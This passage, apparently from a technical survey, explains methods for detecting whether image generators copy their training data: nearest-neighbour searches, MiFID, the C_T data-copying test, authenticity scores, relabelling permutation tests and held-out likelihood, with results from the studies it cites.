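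Even an exhaustive search detects only copies that the generator happens to produce. Van den Burg and Williams measured memorisation in VAEs directly by comparing the probability of each training image under models trained with and without it. They also computed how close the model's samples came to each training image, relative to validation images. For a VAE trained on celebrity faces, the two measures were not strongly related. Some images strongly affected the model even though no sample came unusually close to them.

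### What large searches have found

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training set, and generated about 1.05 million images. Using their adjusted distance, they found 1,280 different training images among the samples, or about 2.5% of the dataset. They counted each training image only once, so at least 0.12% of the samples were copies. At that rate, a random panel of 20 samples would contain no copies about 98% of the time. The models had FIDs below 4. Each trained on only 25,000 images, which makes copying more likely than with the full dataset.

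Somepalli and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size by generating 10,000 images from each of three models trained on celebrity faces. Most samples from the model trained on 300 faces were extremely similar to training images. With 3,000 faces, copies were blatant but infrequent. With the full dataset of 30,000, the samples were no closer to the training images than those images were to one another.

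The ImageNet search covered 1,000 samples from each of 100 classes and found no significant copying. If the search was reliable, finding no copies among 100,000 samples puts the share of copies below about 0.003%. This result for one class-conditional model does not carry over to text-to-image models, which respond to much more specific prompts.

Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images from 9,000 captions chosen at random from the 12-million-image part of LAION. About 170 of the images, or 1.9%, had a similarity above 0.5 to a training image. None of the generated images matched the picture its caption came from. Certain phrases made copying more likely, and adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt reproduced a particular sofa about 20% of the time.

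The true rate could be higher or lower than 1.9%. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it missed copies of images outside that subset, such as Munch's *The Scream*, which the model reproduced. But captions taken from the training data may trigger more copying than ordinary requests do.

To find the worst cases, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Different random starts normally give different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged images with the training set and found 94 copies by pixel distance, a total that rose to 109 after inspection by eye. The method misses most captions that produce copies only rarely. A caption that produced a copy once in 100 attempts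 would yield about five in 500, and the method would flag it only about 3% of the time.

The same procedure on Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, found copies for 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated captions. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises much more than Stable Diffusion. The two rates are hard to compare, because the 1,000 most duplicated captions are more likely to produce copies than the 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. Their test on unusual images is better evidence. They tried to extract the training images that least resembled the others, and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen but none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. The three had no duplicates in the training set.

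| Model | What the researchers generated | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 diffusion models | 1.05 million random samples | 1,280 training images |
| ImageNet diffusion model | 100,000 samples in 100 classes | None |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 images from random captions | About 170 images, some copied only in part |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 images for each of 350,000 captions | 109 training images |
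| Imagen | 500 images for each of 1,000 captions | 23 training images |

Research in 2026 still builds on these counts. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the CIFAR-10 count depended on several models and a searchable training set, and it proposes finding candidates from a single model's behaviour during denoising. Huang and colleagues tested their detection method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 captions of images known to be duplicated in LAION. Their results measure how well the method detects or prevents known copies, not how often users of a current model would receive one.

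Outsiders often can't search for the nearest training images because they don't have the training set. Imagen's is not public, so Nasr and colleagues could not print the pairs they had found. Only the developers of such a model can run the full procedure, so readers have to rely on the counts and controls they publish.

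## Statistical tests for copying

A nearest-neighbour search gives pairs of images and the distances between them, but it does not determine which distances are small enough to indicate copying. A statistical test provides a criterion by comparing them with the distances that would occur without copying. No version of the generator that is known not to copy is available for this comparison, so every test needs a substitute, and a poor substitute produces wrong results.

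### The Kaggle dog competition

The competition that Bai and colleagues ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, used a fixed threshold. Contestants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs and wrote code that trained a generator within nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. Each submission produced 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Over two months, 924 teams made 11,192 submissions, and the top five won $2,000 each.

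The organisers read the code of the 1,000 best submissions and found four ways of cheating, and the cheating entries had the best FIDs. Some entrants cropped, blended or added noise to training photographs. Others passed the photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and submitted the slightly degraded results. A third group trained a network to turn a separate input code into each photograph. The most elaborate entries were GANs built to memorise. Their discriminator first learned only to recognise training photographs and then stayed fixed, while the generator learned to produce images that the discriminator would classify as training photographs.

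To penalise such entries automatically, the organisers ranked submissions by the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID), which multiplies FID by a penalty $m_\tau$:

$$\mathrm{MiFID} = m_\tau\cdot\mathrm{FID},\qquad m_\tau=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s<\tau\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$s=\operatorname*{mean}_{g}\Big(1-\max_{t}\,\lvert\cos(g,t)\rvert\Big)$$

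Here $g$ runs over the feature vectors of the generated images, $t$ runs over those of the training images, and cos is the cosine similarity. So $s$ is the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.2. An entry that copies training images and has an FID of 12 and $s$ = 0.1 gets a MiFID of 120. An entry that doesn't copy and has an FID of 60 and $s$ = 0.25 gets a MiFID of 60, so it ranks higher.

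Because $s$ is an average, MiFID can miss partial copying. If a tenth of the second entry's images were exact copies, $s$ would fall only to 0.225 and MiFID would not penalise the entry.

The organisers set the threshold τ after the competition closed. They roughly labelled some submissions as honest or cheating, then chose the network and threshold that best separated the two groups. The groups still overlapped slightly, so teams could appeal against a penalty, and the organisers checked code by hand. The penalty cut their reviewing time to about a fifth. They recommend MiFID for screening contest entries, not as a general replacement for FID. A threshold fitted to the cheating submissions in one contest would need refitting for any other dataset.

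### What the correlation between FID and distance means

Among the 500 legitimate submissions, FID and the distance $s$ had a correlation above 0.95 on both leaderboards, which used different networks. Bai and colleagues conclude that models with better FIDs memorise more, and that unintentional memorisation is a serious and possibly widespread problem. They accept that some correlation is natural, since a good model produces images close to the training data. But the correlation also held among the top 100 submissions, whose quality people could hardly tell apart. Bai and colleagues would expect a fair quality score to be unrelated to $s$ in that group.

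The correlation has a simpler explanation. A malformed dog is far from every real photograph, whether or not the photograph was in the training set, and as a generator improves, its dogs get closer to all real dogs. FID and $s$ were also computed from the same network's features, so any flaw that affects those features raises both. Marion and Wu saw the same effect in diffusion models, whose samples stayed almost equally far from training and test images.

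Distance to the training set can separate these explanations only when compared with distance to dog photographs that the generators never saw. If the distance to the training photographs had fallen faster than the distance to the unseen ones as model quality rose, that would be evidence of memorisation. The private leaderboard's reference set included dog photographs from other sources, so the organisers had material for this comparison, but the correlation they report does not include it.

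### Ranking distances to the training set

The data-copying test of Meehan and colleagues does use held-out images. It assumes that samples from a good generator should be about as far from the training set as new real images are. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images, it runs as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each generated and each held-out image to its nearest training image.
2. Rank all $m+n$ distances together, from the smallest (rank 1) to the largest.
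3. Add up the ranks of the generated images to get $R$, and compute $U = R - m(m+1)/2$. This is the number of pairs, one generated and one held-out image, in which the generated image is further from the training set.
4. Convert $U$ into a standard score:

$$Z_U=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

If both sets of distances come from the same distribution, $U$ averages $mn/2$ and $Z_U$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A strongly negative $Z_U$ indicates copying, and a strongly positive one indicates underfitting.

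For example, suppose four generated images are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 7 and four held-out images are at 5, 6, 8 and 9. The generated images have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, so $R$ = 12 and $U$ = 2. The generated image is further away in only two of the 16 pairs. The expected value of $U$ is 8 and its standard deviation is 3.46, so $Z_U$ = −1.73. With 100 images of each kind and the same proportion of pairs, $Z_U$ would be −9.2. The score therefore moves further from zero as the number of images grows, so it does not measure how much a model copies.

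A generator may copy in one part of the data and underfit in another, as a VAE trained on handwritten digits did. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training images into cells with k-means, a method that groups nearby points, and compute $Z_U$ separately in each cell $\pi$. The overall statistic is a weighted average:

$$C_T=\frac{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)\,Z_U(\pi)}{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)}$$

$P_n(\pi)$ is the share of held-out images in cell $\pi$, and the sum covers only cells with enough generated images. $Z_U$ was −8.54 in one of the VAE's cells and +3.30 in another. With equal weights, those two cells would average −2.62, and two cells at −6 and +6 would average zero, so an author should report the cell scores as well as $C_T$.

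Meehan and colleagues tried the test on kernel density estimates, where they could control copying exactly by narrowing the bell curves. On two-dimensional data, $C_T$ was close to zero at the width with the highest likelihood and fell sharply at narrower widths, while a Fréchet distance hardly changed. On handwritten digits, the test wrongly indicated slight overfitting at the best width. Scores there ranged from about −13 to +13 across the change from overfitting to underfitting, although −13 would be overwhelming evidence of copying if $C_T$ were a true standard score.

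They also tested BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, on three image classes. Its truncation setting limits the random inputs, which makes the images better but less varied. $C_T$ stayed well below zero until they had almost removed the limit. They interpret this as the generator putting too much probability near its training images, but concentrating samples in the densest part of the data could produce the same scores without copying. The network was the same at every setting, and less varied samples fall mostly in that dense part, where real images of every kind are close by. The test was also coarse, because 50 held-out images per class allowed only three cells.

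### Counting copies of each training image

Cells found by k-means may be too large to isolate copying. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, two of whom had worked on the earlier test, define copying around each training image instead. Let $p$ be the true distribution and $q$ the generator's. A sample $x'$ is a copy of training image $x$ if some ball $B$ centred on $x$ contains $x'$ and satisfies

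$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma$$

The user chooses λ, which sets how over-represented the ball must be among generated samples, and γ, which limits the share of real images it can contain. The experiment used λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025. Suppose a ball around one training photograph contains one in 10,000 real images. With these settings, if at least 20 in 10,000 of the generator's samples fall inside it, the test counts those samples as copies. The data-copy rate is the share of all samples that are copies. It is 0 for a perfect generator and 1 for the replay model.

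The method needs no held-out images, but it has to estimate $p(B)$ for balls so small that they may contain only their own training image. It therefore measures a larger ball with the same centre and scales down, assuming that probability shrinks as a power of the radius. If the data vary in $k$ dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius has $10^{-k}$ of the probability, which is a hundredth in two dimensions. For images, $k$ also has to be estimated, and an error of two dimensions would change the estimate of $p(B)$ for that smaller ball a hundredfold, five times the margin that λ = 20 allows.

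Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate with enough training data if the true distribution is smooth, and that no method can guarantee this without some smoothness. The proof also assumes that the number of generated samples grows with the square of the training-set size. For 50,000 training images, that square is 2.5 billion before it is multiplied by several other factors.

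They compared the two methods on points scattered around two interlocking crescents, with 2,000 training points. Part of the generator's output copied 20 of those points with slight noise, and the rest was true data with heavy noise added to mask the copying. Their method detected copying at every rate tested, from 10% upwards, and found none for a perfect generator. The older test never detected copying with a single cell. It needed 40% copies with five or ten cells, and 30% with 20 cells. This confirms that underfitting can hide copying from the older test, though the data were two-dimensional and the generator was built for the purpose.

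Distance-based definitions also miss transformed copies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images. The outputs would be far from the originals in pixel space, so the method would find no copies.

### Authenticity

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, offer a simpler rule that judges each sample separately. They treat the generator as a mixture. With probability $A$, the authenticity, it produces something new, and with probability $1-A$ it returns a training example with a little noise. To classify a sample, they find its nearest training example and compare two distances:

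- $d_g$, from the sample to that training example
- $d_r$, from that training example to its own nearest neighbour in the training set

A generated sample is unauthentic if $d_g \le d_r$. For example, a generated scan counts as a copy if it is 0.20 from its nearest training scan ($d_g$) and that training scan is 0.25 from the nearest other training scan ($d_r$). The estimate of $A$ is the share of generated samples that pass this test.

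Alaa and colleagues applied the rule to entries from the 2020 Hide-and-Seek competition, in which entrants produced synthetic records of intensive-care patients. The judges had scored 16 entries by how well predictive models trained on the synthetic data worked. The winning entry had only added random noise to the real records, and under the rule it was among the least authentic.

A perfect generator would score well below 100%. A sample fails when it and its nearest training example are each other's nearest neighbours, and this happens often when both come from the same distribution. For points spread evenly at random in two dimensions, about 62% have such a mutual neighbour, and the figure tends to 50% as the number of dimensions grows. A perfect generator would therefore score between about 38% and 50% on such data. This contradicts the assumption by Alaa and colleagues that the chance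 of a new sample failing approaches zero as the training set grows.

How to interpret their results depends on the baseline. They trained a generator on the records of 99,557 Brazilian COVID-19 patients and, at one setting, measured an authenticity of 0.4. They take this to mean that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed, but a generator with no memorisation could score about the same. They also suggest discarding unauthentic samples, which would remove half or more of a perfect generator's output.

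### Checking the tests on 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested these measures on a much larger scale. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models trained on four datasets and searched for copies with the adjusted pixel distance from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Most of the CIFAR-10 models produced exact copies, but the search found no conclusive pixel-level copying on the three larger datasets.

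Both $C_T$ and authenticity detect copying when it is the only thing that varies. Stein and colleagues used a VAE trained on faces to rebuild its training images with increasing accuracy. $C_T$ fell from positive to strongly negative, and the share of authentic samples fell from almost 100% to 20%.

The measures did much worse on the real generators. Stein and colleagues compared them with the share of copies that the search had found on CIFAR-10. Authenticity had no consistent relation to that share, but $C_T$ moved in the right direction with most networks' features. They then replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorised, and the results hardly changed. Something other than memorisation must therefore dominate both measures. A third measure, the overfitting component of Feature Likelihood Divergence, does not use the training set in this way, but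 it also failed to track the share of copies.

To find out what the measures respond to, they drew 1,000 training points from five clusters in two dimensions and scored imaginary generators with known faults.

| Generated points | Authentic | $C_T$ | Modified $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New points from the true distribution | 41.2% | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the centres of the five clusters | 20.0% | −16.14 | −0.86 |
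| Replay of the training points | 0.0% | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 46.6% | 7.16 | −0.62 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 77.3% | 18.42 | 1.37 |

The perfect generator's authenticity was 41.2%, close to the 38% that the mutual-neighbour argument predicts, and the worst generator had the highest authenticity. $C_T$ was −16 for a generator that had lost nearly all its variety without copying anything, because its samples were near cluster centres, which are close to many training points.

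The same pattern appears in the real models. On CIFAR-10, 72% of real test images were authentic, compared with 77% to 94% of the samples from each of the 13 generators. $C_T$ was between 43 and 69 for all 13, which indicates underfitting, although most of them did copy. Guidance makes samples match their class more strongly but reduces their variety. On ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT had a $C_T$ of 34 at an ordinary guidance setting and −43 at a strong one. The loss of variety explains this change without any copying, though guidance might make a network copy more often.

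Stein and colleagues partly repaired $C_T$ by swapping the roles of the training and generated sets. The modified version tests whether training images are closer to the generated images than held-out images are. It scored the cluster centres −0.86 and the replay −16.71, so it separated the two faults. On the real models, its scores still did not correlate well with the share of copies. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with the adjusted distance, even though that takes labour and tuning.

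### Relabelling the real images

The modified $C_T$ compares how close training images and held-out images are to the generator's samples. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, October 2026) turns that comparison into an exact test. The test uses the generated samples, some of the training images and an equal number of held-out images. The user chooses a statistic that is larger when the samples are closer to the training images than to the held-out ones. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour fraction, the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image.

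If the generator has no special relation to its training images, the labels "training" and "held-out" are interchangeable. The test therefore pools the real images, relabels a random half of them as training, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

where $c$ is the number of relabellings that give a statistic at least as large as the true labels do. If four of 199 relabellings reach the real value, $p$ = 5/200 = 0.025. Without any dependence on the training images, the real labelling is as likely to rank in one place as in another, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any number of images, with no bell-curve approximation.

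In one example, the data are 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Three generators each draw 500 points from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, without using the training points. A fourth generator takes 20% of its samples from the training set. The average distance from a held-out point to its nearest training point is 2.14.

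| | $s$ = 0.7 | $s$ = 1.0 | $s$ = 1.3 | $s$ = 1.0, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples copied | None | None | None | 20% |
| Mean distance from a sample to the training set | 1.77 | 2.18 | 2.69 | 1.80 |
| $Z_U$ | −9.8 | +0.7 | +10.3 | −3.7 |
| Relabelling p-value | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.0005 |

The generator with $s$ = 0.7 concentrates its samples in the middle of the data, where they are closer to the training points than new data would be. The older test gives this generator −9.8, a stronger sign of copying than the real copier's −3.7. But its samples are just as close to the held-out points, so relabelling makes no difference and the p-value is 0.91. For the real copier, no relabelling reached the value from the true labels, so its p-value is the smallest possible with 1,999 relabellings.

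Majhi and Bagchi point out that the older test is valid for testing the hypothesis that generated and held-out images are equally likely to be closer to the training set. It is a mistake to treat a rejection of that hypothesis as proof of copying.

### Results on 29 generators

They then trained 29 small generators on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 samples from each. They counted a sample as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. Four diffusion models, trained on 100 to 500 images, produced copies in at least a fifth of their samples. They set aside one borderline model with 24 copies. Of the remaining 24 models, the 11 diffusion models produced at most six copies each, and the 13 VAEs and GANs produced none.

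| Statistic | Reference | Copiers detected, of 4 | Non-copiers flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$, the older test | Standard bell curve | 4 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction | Relabelling | 4 | 7 |
| $Z_U$ | Relabelling | 4 | 5 |
| Near-duplicate count | Relabelling | 4 | 0 |

The near-duplicate count is the number of samples within the quarter-spacing cut-off of a training image, minus the number within the same cut-off of a held-out image. After relabelling, $Z_U$ averaged about −11 for the diffusion models trained on 200 images and about +14 for one GAN, whereas the bell curve assumes an average of zero. Measured in pixels, a diffusion model's samples tend to be closer to every real image than real images are to one another, and a GAN's samples tend to be further away.

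The seven models that the nearest-neighbour fraction flagged were not strictly false alarms. One, a GAN trained on only 50 images, had overfitted without copying. Of its samples, 84% were closer to a training image than to a held-out one, but none was a near-duplicate. An author can therefore report both the nearest-neighbour fraction, as a test for overfitting, and the near-duplicate count, as a test for copying.

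The count's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the same quarter-spacing rule to decide which generators copied. A statistic that counts samples inside the cut-off is unlikely to flag a model that has none there. The result does show that relabelling the count detects all four heavy copiers. Majhi and Bagchi also found that varying the cut-off between 0.15 and 0.5 of the spacing changed the verdict for three of the six borderline generators.

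They prefer a related statistic that combines every cut-off up to a quarter of the spacing and counts each copied image once. Its result depended less on the cut-off, changing for two of the six. It flagged one of the 24 non-copiers, about the number expected by chance at a 5% level. For the borderline model with 24 copies, it gave a p-value of 0.055 or 0.02, depending on the held-out images.

### How much copying the test can detect

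To measure sensitivity, Majhi and Bagchi took 500 samples from a model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with near-copies of different training images. The near-duplicate count detected copying in every repetition with ten copies, 2% of the samples, and in most repetitions with five. The nearest-neighbour fraction needed about 50 copies.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer for the count. Suppose the samples include near-duplicates of $k$ different training images and of no held-out image. A relabelling matches the real count only if it puts all $k$ images in the training half, which happens with probability about $(1/2)^k$. This is 0.06 for four images, 0.03 for five and 0.001 for ten, so the test needs at least five different copied images to reach the 5% level.

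The test can therefore miss a model that constantly copies one image. If 100 samples were near-duplicates of a single training image, half of the relabellings would also put that image in the training half, and the p-value would be about 0.5. A nearest-neighbour search would find the copies immediately, so it makes sense to run that search first.

The test can also miss copying when the training set is large, because it includes only some of the training images. The study used at most 2,000 training images and as many held-out ones. Suppose a model trained on 50,000 images produces 500 samples, and 100 of them are copies of different training images. Only about four of the copies would match a training image in the test, and the p-value would be about 0.06. Using more samples and more real images solves this. If the test included 10,000 of the 50,000 training images and 5,000 samples, a model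 that copies 1% of the time would produce about 50 copies, and about ten would match.

### Running the test

1. Before training, set aside held-out images at random, keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split.
2. Draw equal numbers of training and held-out images at random.
3. Fix the feature space, the statistic and the cut-off before looking at the results.
4. Generate the samples with the settings used for the headline score, and compute the statistic.
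5. Relabel the real images at least 999 times, recomputing the statistic each time. The distances stay the same, so the computer needs to measure them only once.
6. Report the p-value with the number of copies found, the number of different images copied, and the sizes of all three sets.

The random split in step 1 makes the test exact. A separately collected test set may differ from the training set, which could make even a perfect generator seem to favour its training images. Majhi and Bagchi ran their tests with CIFAR-10's official test images and again with randomly withheld training images. The nearest-neighbour fraction flagged seven non-copiers each time, but not the same seven. For one non-copier trained on 5,000 images, the p-value rose from 0.016 with the official test images to 0.77 with the random split.

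A test on 500 samples can easily miss five copied images, so a high p-value does not show that a model copies nothing. The upper limit on the copying rate, calculated from the number of samples searched, still belongs beside the test result.

### Web-scale training sets

Text-to-image models rarely come with a random held-out set. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION without one, so Majhi and Bagchi had to use substitutes. They took 61 training images that earlier work had found the model to reproduce and compared them with similar training images that it did not reproduce. The test detected the copying every time, but it was no longer exact, because it assumed that the two groups were interchangeable. One of their checks contradicted this assumption, since $Z_U$, even with relabelling, also flagged samples from ordinary captions that copied nothing.

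Developers could withhold a random sample of web images from training, but they would first have to remove duplicates. LAION contains so many duplicates that a large share of the withheld images would otherwise have copies in the training set.

To test a single image, Majhi and Bagchi generate several pictures from its caption and take the median of their similarities to the image. They do the same for 300 control captions whose images the model has not memorised. The p-value is (1 + the number of controls with an equal or higher median) / 301. At a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that at most about one in 20 flagged images should be a false alarm, the test confirmed 36 of the 61 images.

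The controls have to go through exactly the same steps as the candidates. An alternative test, which checks whether pictures generated from a caption resemble its own image more than they resemble random images, wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls because a caption describes its image. A picture generated from "red bicycle on a beach" will resemble the original photograph more than a random one, even if the model has never copied anything.

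The audit also changed the measured effect of methods for preventing copying. Under the usual rule, which flags an image if any generated picture has a similarity above 0.5 to it, inserting random tokens into the prompts reduced the number of flagged images from 39 to 22. The audit's count fell from 36 to 11. Part of the difference arises because the audit uses the median similarity, which reflects typical output and misses occasional copies that the usual rule would flag. When the researchers applied the same calibration to the highest similarity instead, the audit confirmed about 46 of the 61 images.

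These tests cannot find copies of images missing from the candidate list, and the list can also be wrong. For Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi used captions to match prompts known to trigger copying to 164 source images, and the audit confirmed none of them. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 generated pictures closely resembled some image on the list. Most of the sources were a flooring company's product photographs, many showing the same room with different floors, and the model had memorised the room. When the researchers compared each prompt's pictures with all the candidates together, 189 of 197 prompts stood out from the controls, though the generic control captions match pictures of floors imperfectly.

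## Likelihood on held-out data

Tests for copying examine samples, so they can miss a training image that a generator has stored but rarely produces. If the generator gives a density, an author can compute the likelihood of the training and held-out images without sampling.

### Why a copier gets a poor held-out score

Suppose the training points are 0 and 1 and the held-out point is 0.5. One model copies the training data by placing a bell curve of width 0.01 on each point. The other uses a single bell curve with mean 0.5 and width 0.5. The table gives their average log densities in nats.

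| Model | Training points | Held-out point |
|---|---|---|
| Two curves of width 0.01, at 0 and 1 | 2.99 | −1,246 |
| One curve of width 0.5, at 0.5 | −0.73 | −0.23 |

The held-out point is 50 widths away from both of the copier's curves, which contributes −50²/2 = −1,250 to its log density. The height of the narrow curves adds back only 3.7. A density must integrate to one, so a model that concentrates it on the training points leaves almost none elsewhere, and the logarithm turns that tiny density into a huge penalty.

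If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the model, the average log density on new data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ln q(x)] = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so the true distribution gets the best possible average log-likelihood, and any other model is worse by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. The replay model, which scores well on IS and FID, is infinitely worse because it gives zero probability to every new image.

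An author needs both the training and held-out averages. The copier has by far the better training score, so that score alone is useless. The gap between the two averages is not enough either, because an untrained model that spreads its density evenly has no gap but scores poorly on both sets.

### Reporting bits per dimension

Autoregressive models and normalising flows give an exact likelihood, VAEs and diffusion models only a bound, and GANs neither. Papers usually convert the likelihood to bits per dimension, where $D$ is the number of pixel values in an image (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10):

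$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 P(x)}{D}$$

Lower bits per dimension are better. A model that made all 256 levels of every pixel equally likely would score 8 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension amounts to about 21 nats per image.

Pixel values are whole numbers, but most of these models define a density over continuous values. A model can therefore raise its likelihood without limit, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes on the 256 possible levels. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log density on the noisy images then cannot exceed the average log-probability the model gives to the original whole-number images. The negative of that average log density, in bits per pixel value, is therefore an upper limit on the bits needed to compress the images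 without loss.

The two sets must go through identical preprocessing. For example, dividing the pixel values by 256 multiplies the density by 256 in every dimension, so a score of 3 bits per dimension would become −5. The procedure is:

1. Use a held-out set chosen at random from the same source as the training set.
2. Apply the same cropping, scaling and noise to both sets.
3. Switch off dropout and any other randomness meant only for training.
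4. Compute bits per dimension for every image and keep the individual values.
5. Report both averages with their standard errors, and state whether they are exact or bounds.

A VAE's bound on the likelihood depends on its encoder, the network that produces a code for each image, and the encoder is fitted only to training images. If it produces worse codes for held-out images, the bound is looser for them, so a gap appears between training and held-out images even if the rest of the model has not overfitted. Van den Burg and Williams got a closer estimate of the likelihood by drawing several codes for each image and weighting them.

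Zhang and colleagues object that densities take too much computation for large diffusion models, and that a density is undefined away from the thin surface on which real images lie. They propose the probability flow distance instead, which measures how far apart two models' images are when both models start from the same random noise. One of the two must be a model of the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues use the larger model that their small models learn from, but an author who trains on photographs has no such model.

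### High likelihood with poor samples, and the reverse

Theis and colleagues showed that a model's likelihood reveals little about the quality of its samples. Take a good model $p$ and a model $q$ that produces only noise, and draw 99% of samples from $q$. For any image $x$,

$$\ln\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \ln p(x) - \ln 100$$

Replacing 99 of every 100 of a model's samples with noise lowers its log-likelihood by at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, so a model that scored 2.990 on its own would score 2.992 at worst. The gap between different models can be thousands of nats.

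A model can also produce excellent pictures but have a very poor held-out likelihood, for example if it stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise to them.

The inequality also limits how well held-out likelihood can detect copying. If $q$ stores the training images instead of producing noise, 99% of the samples are copies, but the held-out score gets worse by at most 0.002 bits per dimension. The training score does reveal the copying. If $q$ stores 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and adds noise with a standard deviation of one pixel level, the model would score about 1.4 bits per dimension on the training images and about 3.0 on held-out images.

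The gap shows that the model has stored its training images, but it reveals almost nothing about how often the model reproduces them. If copies made up 1% of the samples instead of 99%, the training score would change by only another 0.002 bits. If the model had stored only 500 of the 50,000 images, the average training score would improve by about 0.016 bits, which is easy to overlook.

Likelihood is more informative about other uses of a model, such as filling in missing pixels or classifying images. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture with 99% noise would still do these tasks well. The noise component assigns so little density to a real image that the good component determines nearly all of the answer.

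### Why Parzen estimates mislead

The Parzen window estimate puts a bell curve on each generated image, and the evaluator has to choose the curves' width. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) suggests choosing the width based on the likelihood of a validation set.

In high dimensions, almost every test image is far from every generated one, so the curves have to be wide and the resulting density poorly approximates the model's own. Theis and colleagues showed this on patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, using a Gaussian model whose true likelihood they could compute. Even with a very large number of samples, the estimate was far from the true value.

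The estimate also ranks models wrongly. The clustering model that outscored real MNIST digits returned one of 10,000 cluster centres at random. Its true log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it can produce only those 10,000 pictures. It probably scored well because each centre is an average. If a pixel has variance $s^2$ within a cluster, the average squared difference at that pixel is $2s^2$ between two real digits from the cluster, but only $s^2$ between a digit and the centre. New digits are therefore closer on average to the centres than to other real digits, which raises the model's score.

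### A better estimate for GANs

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, explain that a GAN's density at any image is either zero or infinite, because its outputs fill only a thin surface in the space of possible images. They therefore add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to each output, which gives the likelihood

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(x;\,G(z),\,\sigma^2 I\big)\,dz$$

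The generator turns a random input $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The Parzen estimate draws values of $z$ at random and averages the bell curves, but hardly any random $z$ gives an image like $x$. Annealed importance sampling starts from a random $z$ and moves it in many small steps towards inputs whose images resemble $x$. At each step it samples from a distribution proportional to $p(z)\,p_\sigma(x\mid z)^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 1, and it keeps a running weight that corrects for the movement.

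Wu and colleagues checked the method on images that the models had generated, for which the true $z$ was known. Running the steps backwards from that $z$ gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, and running them forwards gives a lower bound. For most models, the method was about 100 times as accurate as the Parzen estimate.

*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* compared a VAE and a GAN with the same architecture, both trained on MNIST. Parzen estimates gave the two roughly the same likelihood, but annealed importance sampling put the VAE several hundred nats higher. The gap in likelihood between training and test images was much smaller for the GAN than for the VAE, which is evidence against the suspicion that GANs simply memorise their training data. However, the GAN did miss some kinds of digit in the training set.

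The scores depend on the size of the added noise, so they are comparable only between models with the same noise. A VAE that could set the noise separately for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, far above the others. Gulrajani and colleagues also mention later work that found the method inaccurate in some cases.

Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, applied this method to newer GANs. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.88 but scored 7.27 bits per dimension on test images, close to the 8 bits of random pixels. The diffusion model DDPM++ had a worse FID of 2.92 but scored a better 2.99 bits. The GAN's true bits per dimension may be lower, because the method gives a lower bound on likelihood and they used only 500 steps, compared with 10,000 in the MNIST study. They did not report training scores, so their results show that these GANs fit new images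 poorly but not whether they overfit.

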